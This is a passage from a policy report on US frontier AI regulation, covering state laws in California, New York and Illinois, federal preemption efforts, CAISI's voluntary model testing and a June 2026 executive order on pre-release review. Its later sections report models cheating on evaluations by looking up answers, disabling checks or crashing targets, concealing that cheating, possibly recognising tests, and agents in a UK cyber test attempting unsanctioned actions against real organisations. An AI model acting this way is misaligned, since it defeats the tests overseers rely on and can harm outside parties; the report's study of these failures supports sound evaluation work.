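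Illinois's SB 315 uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and it had broadly bipartisan sponsors, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a model. Large developers must also provide the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make companies' claims easier to compare, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

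The Illinois law's main new requirement is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. Cooley (2026) says the whole law takes effect on 1 January 2028, but other law firms apply that date only to the audits.

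Cooley suggests that the Illinois law may begin a new phase of regulation based on outside verification as well as disclosure. That seems right, although Illinois is reviving an idea from SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, which also had annual audits. SB 1047's auditors would have checked compliance with all of the developer's safety duties, including the ban on unreasonable risk, while auditors in Illinois check compliance with the framework requirements, and the developer writes the framework. An audit can show that a company broke its own rules, but a company with weak rules could pass easily.

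The table sets out the five texts in order of how much they would restrict a release.

| Law | Developers covered | Duties before or at release | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or fine-tune one above lower thresholds | Publish a safety protocol before training; test the model and add safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | 72 hours | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
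| RAISE as passed (New York, June 2025) | Those that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such training | Publish a safety protocol, record tests, add safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois, signed July 2026) | Those above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a transparency report; large developers also need a framework and, from 2028, annual audits | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
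| RAISE as amended (New York, in effect January 2027) | As in Illinois | Publish a transparency report; large developers also need a framework and a disclosure statement | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 53 (California, in effect since January 2026) | As in Illinois | Publish a transparency report; large developers also need a framework | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |

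The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* is the source for the Illinois reporting deadline, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) is the source for the state's fines. In Illinois and New York, only the state can sue over a violation. Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can seek fines in California too, but that California's law doesn't bar private lawsuits as explicitly.

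### Three federal attempts to displace state law

Republicans in Congress tried to stop state regulation before any of these laws was in force. In 2025 they put a ten-year moratorium into the budget reconciliation bill, a type of bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but not laws that make AI easier to deploy. Its supporters offered to shorten it to five years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

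The moratorium contained no federal safety standard to replace the state laws, so a senator who wanted one national rule for AI could still vote against it. The lopsided result suggests that preemption with nothing in return is very hard to pass, but it doesn't show that 99 senators oppose preemption in general.

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace "50 discordant State ones", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes it. The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job would be to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband programme, known as non-deployment funds. Hochul still signed RAISE eight days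 after the order.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Federal law overrides state law when Congress provides for it in a statute, or when the two conflict, for example when nobody could obey both. No federal statute covers frontier releases, so SB 53 has little to conflict with. The task force can still argue that a state law violates the Constitution, perhaps by burdening commerce between states, but a court has to agree. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president lacks the authority to eliminate state laws or ban state regulation of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

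The threat of litigation may lead states to change their AI laws even without a judgment. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which covered AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that the new version removed many of the safety and testing requirements. It's hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed to the change.

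On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for the same "minimally burdensome" standard. The framework had no legal force, and by publishing it the administration more or less conceded that it needed a statute. EPIC called the framework "light on protection". Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, welcomed it. Hochul signed the RAISE amendments a week later, and Illinois passed its law in the spring.

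On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override state laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the commission adopts the statement, a court would have to decide whether a conflict exists.

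### The case for one national rule

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Schruers set out the industry's main argument at a panel on 1 December 2026. He said that companies operating nationwide face different definitions and sometimes contradictory duties, such as laws that demand age checks while restricting the personal data needed to perform them. He added that the costs fall hardest on small businesses, which may withdraw from some states.

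In November 2025 Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the tech trade group CCIA, estimated that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. He counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. About $561 billion of the total would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

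That leaves only about $39 billion from everything else, so more than 93% of the $600 billion estimate depends on assuming that state laws noticeably slow AI adoption by organizations such as banks and hospitals, that preemption would speed it up again, and that faster adoption would raise productivity and then taxable income. CCIA chose the assumptions about adoption and productivity itself, and Broadband Breakfast notes that no independent estimate supports them.

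The estimate also covers every kind of state AI law, so Congress can't use it to determine what SB 53 or RAISE costs. Frontier laws apply to very few companies and impose no duties on small businesses that merely use AI. California's legislators found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53. Since the three states use nearly the same text, a company can mostly write one framework, publish one report per model and follow the shortest deadline for reporting incidents.

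A better argument for a national rule on frontier models is that the danger is national. If a model helps someone attack the power grid, the damage won't stay in the state where the developer is based. The federal government also has the classified information needed to judge such threats. A state rule also binds people who had no vote on it, and Californians should not necessarily decide when a model becomes available in Texas. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah who argued against broad preemption on the same panel, thought the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

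State laws may not stay similar, either. Illinois has already added audits, and New York's new office can require more reports. Fiefia plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would require safety protocols and incident reports and protect whistleblowers, and legislators there are considering mandatory audits. Dealing with separate auditors and forms in five or six states would be a nuisance even for a large company, though probably not a reason to delay a model.

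### The case for state authority

Defenders of state laws point out that Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. Preemption without a federal replacement would leave frontier developers with no binding disclosure duties, and the moratorium would have kept it that way for up to ten years. Fiefia argued that even a three-year freeze, as in one House proposal, would be too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

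He also used the old argument that states are laboratories of democracy, where legislators can try different rules and Congress can copy the ones that work. There is some evidence that Congress does copy state rules. The Future of Privacy Forum found that a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 took most of its frontier provisions from the laws of California, New York and Illinois. But the states have been copying each other more than experimenting, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. Congress would be copying rules that are popular with legislators, without much evidence yet that those rules make releases safer.

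Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections nationally and to let courts resolve direct contradictions between state and federal requirements. He and Schruers differ mostly on whether a state may go further than Congress. If states may, their attorneys general can still act when federal rules become outdated or an administration decides not to enforce them. But it also means that a federal law never fully settles what companies have to do.

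California and New York have already left some room for a federal standard. Each lets a state office accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of the state's, if the federal rules are at least equivalent. SB 53 also overrides frontier AI rules on catastrophic risk that California's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025, so the state's legislators evidently see a problem with a patchwork of local rules.

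Many disputes about preemption are about how strict the federal rule should be. CCIA and EPIC both want a consistent standard, but CCIA wants a light one and EPIC wants a strict one. Either might accept federal preemption if Congress wrote the standard it wants.

### After the November 2026 elections

*Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Democratic victory upended Republican plans to override state AI laws. A broad moratorium has little chance of passing in the next Congress. The sponsors of the leading House bill are divided over a rewrite that would override weaker state laws but keep stricter ones.

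Such a "floor" would protect most of what the states have done, but it could be awkward to apply. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident and required them to report serious near misses, the federal rule would allow more time than New York's law but cover more events. Someone would have to decide whether New York's rule was "more protective", and if a court compared the laws clause by clause, developers might have to obey parts of both. A floor would also leave the Illinois audits in place unless Congress required something at least as strict, so the industry would still not have its single national rule.

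Claims Journal reports in *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) that Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills once they control Congress. But Trump can still veto bills, and he prefers light regulation. Londono sees this as an opening for a modest law in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Democrats also need Republican votes, and those Republicans may ask for stronger preemption in return. None of the three panelists on 1 December was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

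The states will probably move faster. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats now hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and took full control of six more state governments. Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts more state enforcement against AI companies. None of those five states has a frontier law like California's, but their new attorneys general can use general consumer protection law and could support a frontier bill if legislators proposed one.

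Executive Order 14365 remains in force, and the task force can still sue. Unless a court intervenes, RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027. From the same date, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. If the summaries contain almost nothing, that could mean that releases have been safe or that the definition of an incident is too narrow.

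## Government testing under voluntary agreements

State laws mainly require developers to publish their own account of a model's risks. The federal government can test a model itself, but only if the developer agrees, because no statute gives it a general right of access. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, leads the unclassified tests. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*.

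### What a test involves

The developer gives CAISI access to the model, often in a version with weaker safeguards or none. Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and training that makes a model refuse them. CAISI wants to know what the model could do for someone who got past these safeguards, and a test of the finished product might only record refusals. But the public won't get the version CAISI tests, so a worrying result may only mean that the product needs very good safeguards.

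CAISI focuses on cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes as "demonstrable risks". Some tests are sets of questions. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI developers, introduced a set of 600 chemistry questions built with the center. The questions concern procedures that could help either legitimate chemists or people with harmful aims. Scale tried them on about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models were right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. Even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use, they usually answered it.

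Other tests give the model tools and a practical task, such as breaking into a simulated company network. These take longer, and testers have to repeat each task because a model may succeed once and fail the next time. NIST did not announce a minimum testing period with the 2026 agreements. If a company handed over a model three days before launch, testers might finish only the shorter tests. Trump's June order offers a window of up to 30 days, which is also voluntary.

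The developer gets feedback on the results. Officials from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The public learns the results only if the government or the developer publishes them.

NIST has not announced any power to delay a release under these agreements. It describes their purpose as sharing information and "driving voluntary product improvements". Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. A company might still postpone a launch to fix a problem, if only because ignoring a government warning that later proved right would look terrible.

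### From two developers to five

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order, and on 29 August 2024 the institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company signed a memorandum under which the institute would get access to its major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

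The agreements remained in place after Trump revoked Biden's order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But he still told CAISI to make voluntary agreements and test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. He also told it to compare American and foreign systems, look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' models and help resist "burdensome" foreign regulation.

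On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies with voluntary testing agreements. The new agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements to fit its new instructions. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported.

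By late November the center had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The task list on NIST's CAISSI page is nearly the same as Lutnick's 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### CAISI's money and independence

CAISI has a very small budget for a body meant to check the work of some of the world's richest companies. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in the 2026 fiscal year and set aside $10 million of it for CAISI, according to a letter from Members of the U.S. House (2026) asking for more. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million a year. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that even a minimal version of the center would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards.

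The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts the funding ratio at eight to one, but it leaves out the loan. Either way, the British budget is between $80 million and $90 million.

Some members of Congress want to close this gap. In late June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte offered a committee amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the center would need, FedScoop reported. The bill he wanted to amend, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would at that point have written CAISI's role into law and raised its budget to $20 million, still below IFP's minimum.

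CAISI has had unstable leadership as well as money problems. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the center as acting director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

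The administration also told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter to two White House officials. He accepted that the NSA should handle serious national security questions but argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Budd, 2026). It is reasonable to keep some details secret, since a report on how a model attacks software could help attackers. But there seems to be much less reason to withhold which models CAISI tested, how long it tested them, and whether the developers fixed the problems it found.

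Despite the halt, CAISI published a cyber assessment of a Chinese model in July and later released guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. But a release rule would depend on pre-release test results for American models, and the public has seen few of them.

### What the tests have found

In one published example, which AISI lists under December 2024, the United States and Britain jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its full release. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI also said its work with NIST had yielded insights about two new vulnerabilities.

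CAISI's work on Chinese models shows its methods in more detail. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK and US governments published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had no power over a Chinese company's release, but people could read the findings before the weights were due.

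The testers first used ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. They gave Kimi K3 each vulnerability and measured how far it got towards a working attack. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most cyber-capable models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

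They then gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. It completed the whole attack once, while the two best models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven of their ten attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

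With only ten attempts, one success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so a regulator could not apply a rule that depended on whether a model succeeds "at least 20% of the time" with much confidence. The network was also easier to attack than many real ones because it had a deliberate path to the goal, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access, but the test can't show whether it could get into a well-defended bank.

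OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. CAISI may have reported findings privately.

AISI's access is voluntary too, and it may depend on the US government. In September 2026 AISI wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October Britain's AI minister said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

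### Models that cheat

A model can also pass a test in a way that defeats the test's purpose. Hamin and Edelman, two researchers who described CAISI's experience in late 2025, call this evaluation cheating. They used an AI tool to search records of CAISI's past tests and found models that had looked up the answers online or disabled the checks on their own code.

On two public tests, each kind of cheating that was counted produced a successful solution in 0.3% or less of the records. The figure was 4.8% on an internal CAISI test of attacks on known software flaws, because models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. If a model appeared to solve 20% of the tasks on such a test, cheating at that rate would account for nearly a quarter of its successes. These rates are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed some cases.

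More recent models seem to cheat more often, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Britain's AISI ran cyber tests on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI later asked the models about what they had done, they said it was wrong less than half the time.

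### GPT-5.6 Sol and a 16-hour threshold

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much this can matter to a release decision. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, had access to Sol before its public release. METR's test was private, but a government tester would have faced the same difficulty.

METR tests models on software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which METR estimates it succeeds half the time. R&D World reported that Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated. METR (2026) therefore published three estimates of Sol's time horizon on 26 June 2026.

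Suppose that a law required government review before the release of any model with a time horizon above 16 hours, or two working days.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Would the law require review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
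| As success | Over 270 hours | Estimate far outside the test's reliable range | Yes |

Legislators could try to solve this by writing METR's standard method into the law. Sol would then escape review, with a score about equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6 and below that of Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But under that method, cheating on a task lowers a model's score even if the model could have done the task honestly, so a developer whose model cheated constantly could more easily avoid review.

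Counting cheating as success has the opposite fault, because exploiting a flaw in a test doesn't prove that the model can do two days of real engineering. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model.

The law would also have to deal with the uncertainty in each estimate. The intervals for Sol's two lower estimates run from 5 to 40 hours and from 13 to 11,400 hours, so both include the 16-hour threshold. A developer required to show with 95% confidence that Sol was below the threshold would fail on both estimates, and so would a government required to show that it was above. The burden of proof would therefore decide the case on either estimate, whichever way METR scored the cheating.

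METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is sensible for a researcher, and a law could let officials weigh all the evidence in the same way. But such a law would give officials a lot of discretion, and a developer they ruled against might well complain that the threshold meant nothing.

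Even a precise time horizon would not show whether Sol was safe to release, because a model can work for days on harmless software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, looked at particular dangers. OpenAI treated Sol as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and released it with extra safeguards. Capability scores cannot show whether those safeguards were good enough.

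### Recognising a test

Models can often detect that they are being tested, if only because many tests make it obvious. In AISI's cyber tasks, the model has to find a hidden string called a "flag", which hardly anyone asks for in ordinary work. In CAISI's records, some models searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs of the challenges, which makes little sense unless they had identified the task as an exercise.

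A model that recognises a test could behave better than it would in real use, or fail on purpose to hide an ability. Either would be a worse problem than cheating for a score. The cheating studies don't show that models do this, but they give reason to doubt that reading a model's written reasoning would reveal it. AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in that reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked, so a model might also recognise a test without mentioning it.

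Evaluators have several partial answers. Hamin and Edelman recommend searching the records of each test for cheating, stating the rules clearly and closing loopholes in the tasks. They also want evaluators to agree on which tools a model may use in each test, so that results are comparable. Scale keeps its chemistry questions private so that models can't learn them in training. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, argues that testers must look at every step an AI agent takes, because an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake in the process. He says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

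Testers can also make a test harder to recognise by making it more realistic. AISI tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters disabled. But this makes the test more dangerous, as AISI found in July 2026. Agents in a cyber test spent several days trying to act against real people and organisations, according to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026). AISI found 19 such actions in 122 attempts at two challenges. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that the actions occurred in 10 of the runs, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took some.

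The agents' attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm. Neither model was on sale in the configuration AISI tested. Cutting off internet access would have prevented the incident and would also stop models from looking up answers, but testers would then learn less about how agents behave with the access that paying customers routinely give them.

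## The June 2026 executive order and its unpublished review framework

On 2 June 2026, sixteen months after revoking Biden's reporting rule, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary process for federal officials to see some models before release. The order told officials to design a secret test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to invite developers to share the highest-scoring models, first with the government and then with selected partners. The White House finished the detailed rules, which it calls a framework, by 1 August but has not published them.

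### Claude Mythos and the withdrawn draft

The order followed alarm over Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find security flaws in software with unusual speed and precision. Anthropic withheld it from the public because of safety concerns. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) called it the first model to trigger panic and said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched its capabilities. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", effectively blacklisting it, but the White House was now writing guidance that would let agencies get around that designation and use Anthropic's new models.

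A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so it matters a lot who gets it first. A hospital that can use the model a month before criminals can has time to find and fix some of the flaws in its software. If everyone gets the model on the same day, criminals will probably find flaws at many hospitals before staff can fix them. This helps explain why the order is mostly about the sequence in which people get a model and contains little about whether the developer should release it at all.

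Trump planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The version he signed twelve days later was narrower. It asks developers for up to 30 days of government access before release, while the withdrawn draft had reportedly asked for up to 90.

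Thirty days is probably enough to run most tests of a model's abilities, but it may not be enough to fix the software flaws the model finds. Security researchers who discover a flaw often give the software's maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish the details, and small utilities can take much longer to install the fix. But a 90-day wait would have been a serious burden for developers. Frontier companies release new models every few weeks or months, so a model could have been out of date by the time customers got it.

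### How the order works

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, part of Homeland Security) develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
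2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

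The order does not name any partners, but another section suggests who might benefit. It directs CISA to help get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, to public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and the White House launched it in July under the name GOLD EAGLE. The early access makes most sense as part of this effort, because finding thousands of flaws does little good unless someone organises the repairs.

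The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 September and allowed the full 30 days, the partners could start using it on 1 October. The public would get it later, and the order doesn't say how much later. The total delay could therefore be well over 30 days. It could also be very short, because "up to 30 days" has no minimum.

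In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the review. For a company that releases a model every two months, a 30-day review would take up half the time between releases. The review may delay a release by less than 30 days, since the company can prepare the launch or finish its own safety tests while it waits.

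The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. The order's text would not cover a model that was very good at helping with a biological weapon but poor at hacking, although CAISI could still test it under its separate agreements. The order also sets no standard that a model must meet before release. If a model shows alarming capabilities, officials can warn the developer and help infrastructure operators prepare, but the order gives them no power to stop the release.

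Because the threshold is secret, developers also can't work out for themselves whether a model meets it. Biden's order used a published number of training operations, so a company could tell whether it had to report. Under Trump's order, a developer has to ask, unless the government has already shared its assessments, which it does with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The largest companies will know to ask, but a smaller one whose model turns out to be unexpectedly good at hacking may not.

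The order gives the NSA a central role and the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, only a consulting one. The NSA's expertise makes it a sensible choice, but it also looks for flaws to use against foreign targets, so public safety is not its only interest in a model. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

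### How voluntary the review is

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite it as legal authority to make developers wait for approval. A company that declines the invitation breaks no rule, and the order contains no penalty.

The no-licensing clause limits only what officials can do under section 3 of the order. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers they have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. The clause did not prevent this because the department did not need section 3 to do it.

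Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the review a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. The text of Trump's order contradicts this, because it requires nothing of companies, while Biden's order required them to report. But a company that had watched the government restrict a competitor's product might not feel free to refuse a review. Thierer's claim therefore depends on what happens to developers that refuse, and there is no public example of one that refused and faced consequences for it.

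The order cites only the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and names no statute for the review. This matters little if the review is truly voluntary, since the government usually doesn't need special legal authority to accept an offer of help. The lack of a named statute becomes much more important if officials pressure companies to take part.

### What reporters learned about the framework

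On 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies.

The next day White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller firms among those present. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself, so the smaller firms may have heard less. Nolan reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. Forlini found it unclear whether the text was final.

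Officials told the companies that the White House would not publish the framework. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings and spoke to reporters anonymously. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) has the fullest account. The table compares the Axios and Nolan accounts with the order.

| Subject | The order of 2 June | The framework, according to reporters' sources | Still unknown |
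|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | The threshold, and what "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" mean |
| Open-weight models | No separate rule | Excluded | Whether a developer could submit one anyway |
| Version to submit | Developers can ask about models still under development | As close to the public version as possible | Whether a developer must resubmit a model it changes |
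| Reviewers | The NSA director sets the threshold | Officials from several parts of the administration | Who has the final word, and by what standard |
| Confidentiality | "Appropriate" rules on secrecy, security, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Whose employees, and whether the government receives the model's weights |
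| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose them together | No names or criteria | Who they are, and whether foreign governments qualify |

The reported definition of a covered model differs from the one in the order. "National security risks" could include help with biological weapons, which the order's cyber threshold leaves out. "State-of-the-art" would make the rule narrower over time, because it compares a model with its competitors. A model that could break into a power company would be just as dangerous in 2028 as in 2026, but by 2028 it might be far behind the state of the art. A fixed threshold would still cover it. The framework may well combine the two tests, but outsiders can't check because it is unpublished.

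Nolan writes that companies were told to submit models close to launch rather than early versions. This makes some sense, because officials can learn little about the final product from a half-trained model. But the review then comes after the developer has announced dates, briefed customers and perhaps spent months using the model internally. If officials found a serious problem at that stage, they would be asking for an expensive change.

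The importance of the limits on employees' access depends on whom they cover. Nolan takes them to mean that a developer's own staff could use the model less, or not at all, while the government examines it. If so, the framework would restrict internal use, which most release rules do not. But the order describes insider-risk and confidentiality requirements as conditions on the government's access, so the limits might apply only to government employees, to keep them from leaking or stealing the model.

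Leaving out open-weight models is the oddest choice if the aim is security, because review before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards. The framework reportedly also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Nolan points out that the exclusion removes the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. Including them would have achieved little, though, because a Chinese company is unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model to the NSA. The exclusion matters more for American developers of open models, who might have taken part.

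Those developers face one hurdle fewer than their closed competitors, but some of them fear that customers will treat the government's review as an endorsement and come to prefer closed models that have undergone it. Nvidia, whose chief executive is a prominent supporter of open models, took part in the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Sources told Axios that the participants discussed open models, but did not say what anyone argued.

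### The dispute over secrecy

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which many people had therefore expected to read. The White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. The White House did not respond when the news site Semafor asked for its reasons.

Some reasons for keeping the framework unpublished are easy to guess. A developer that knew the benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold, and test questions no longer measure a model's ability once they are in its training data. A list of trusted partners would show foreign spies which organisations have early access to a powerful hacking tool. Details of how the government stores the models would help thieves steal them.

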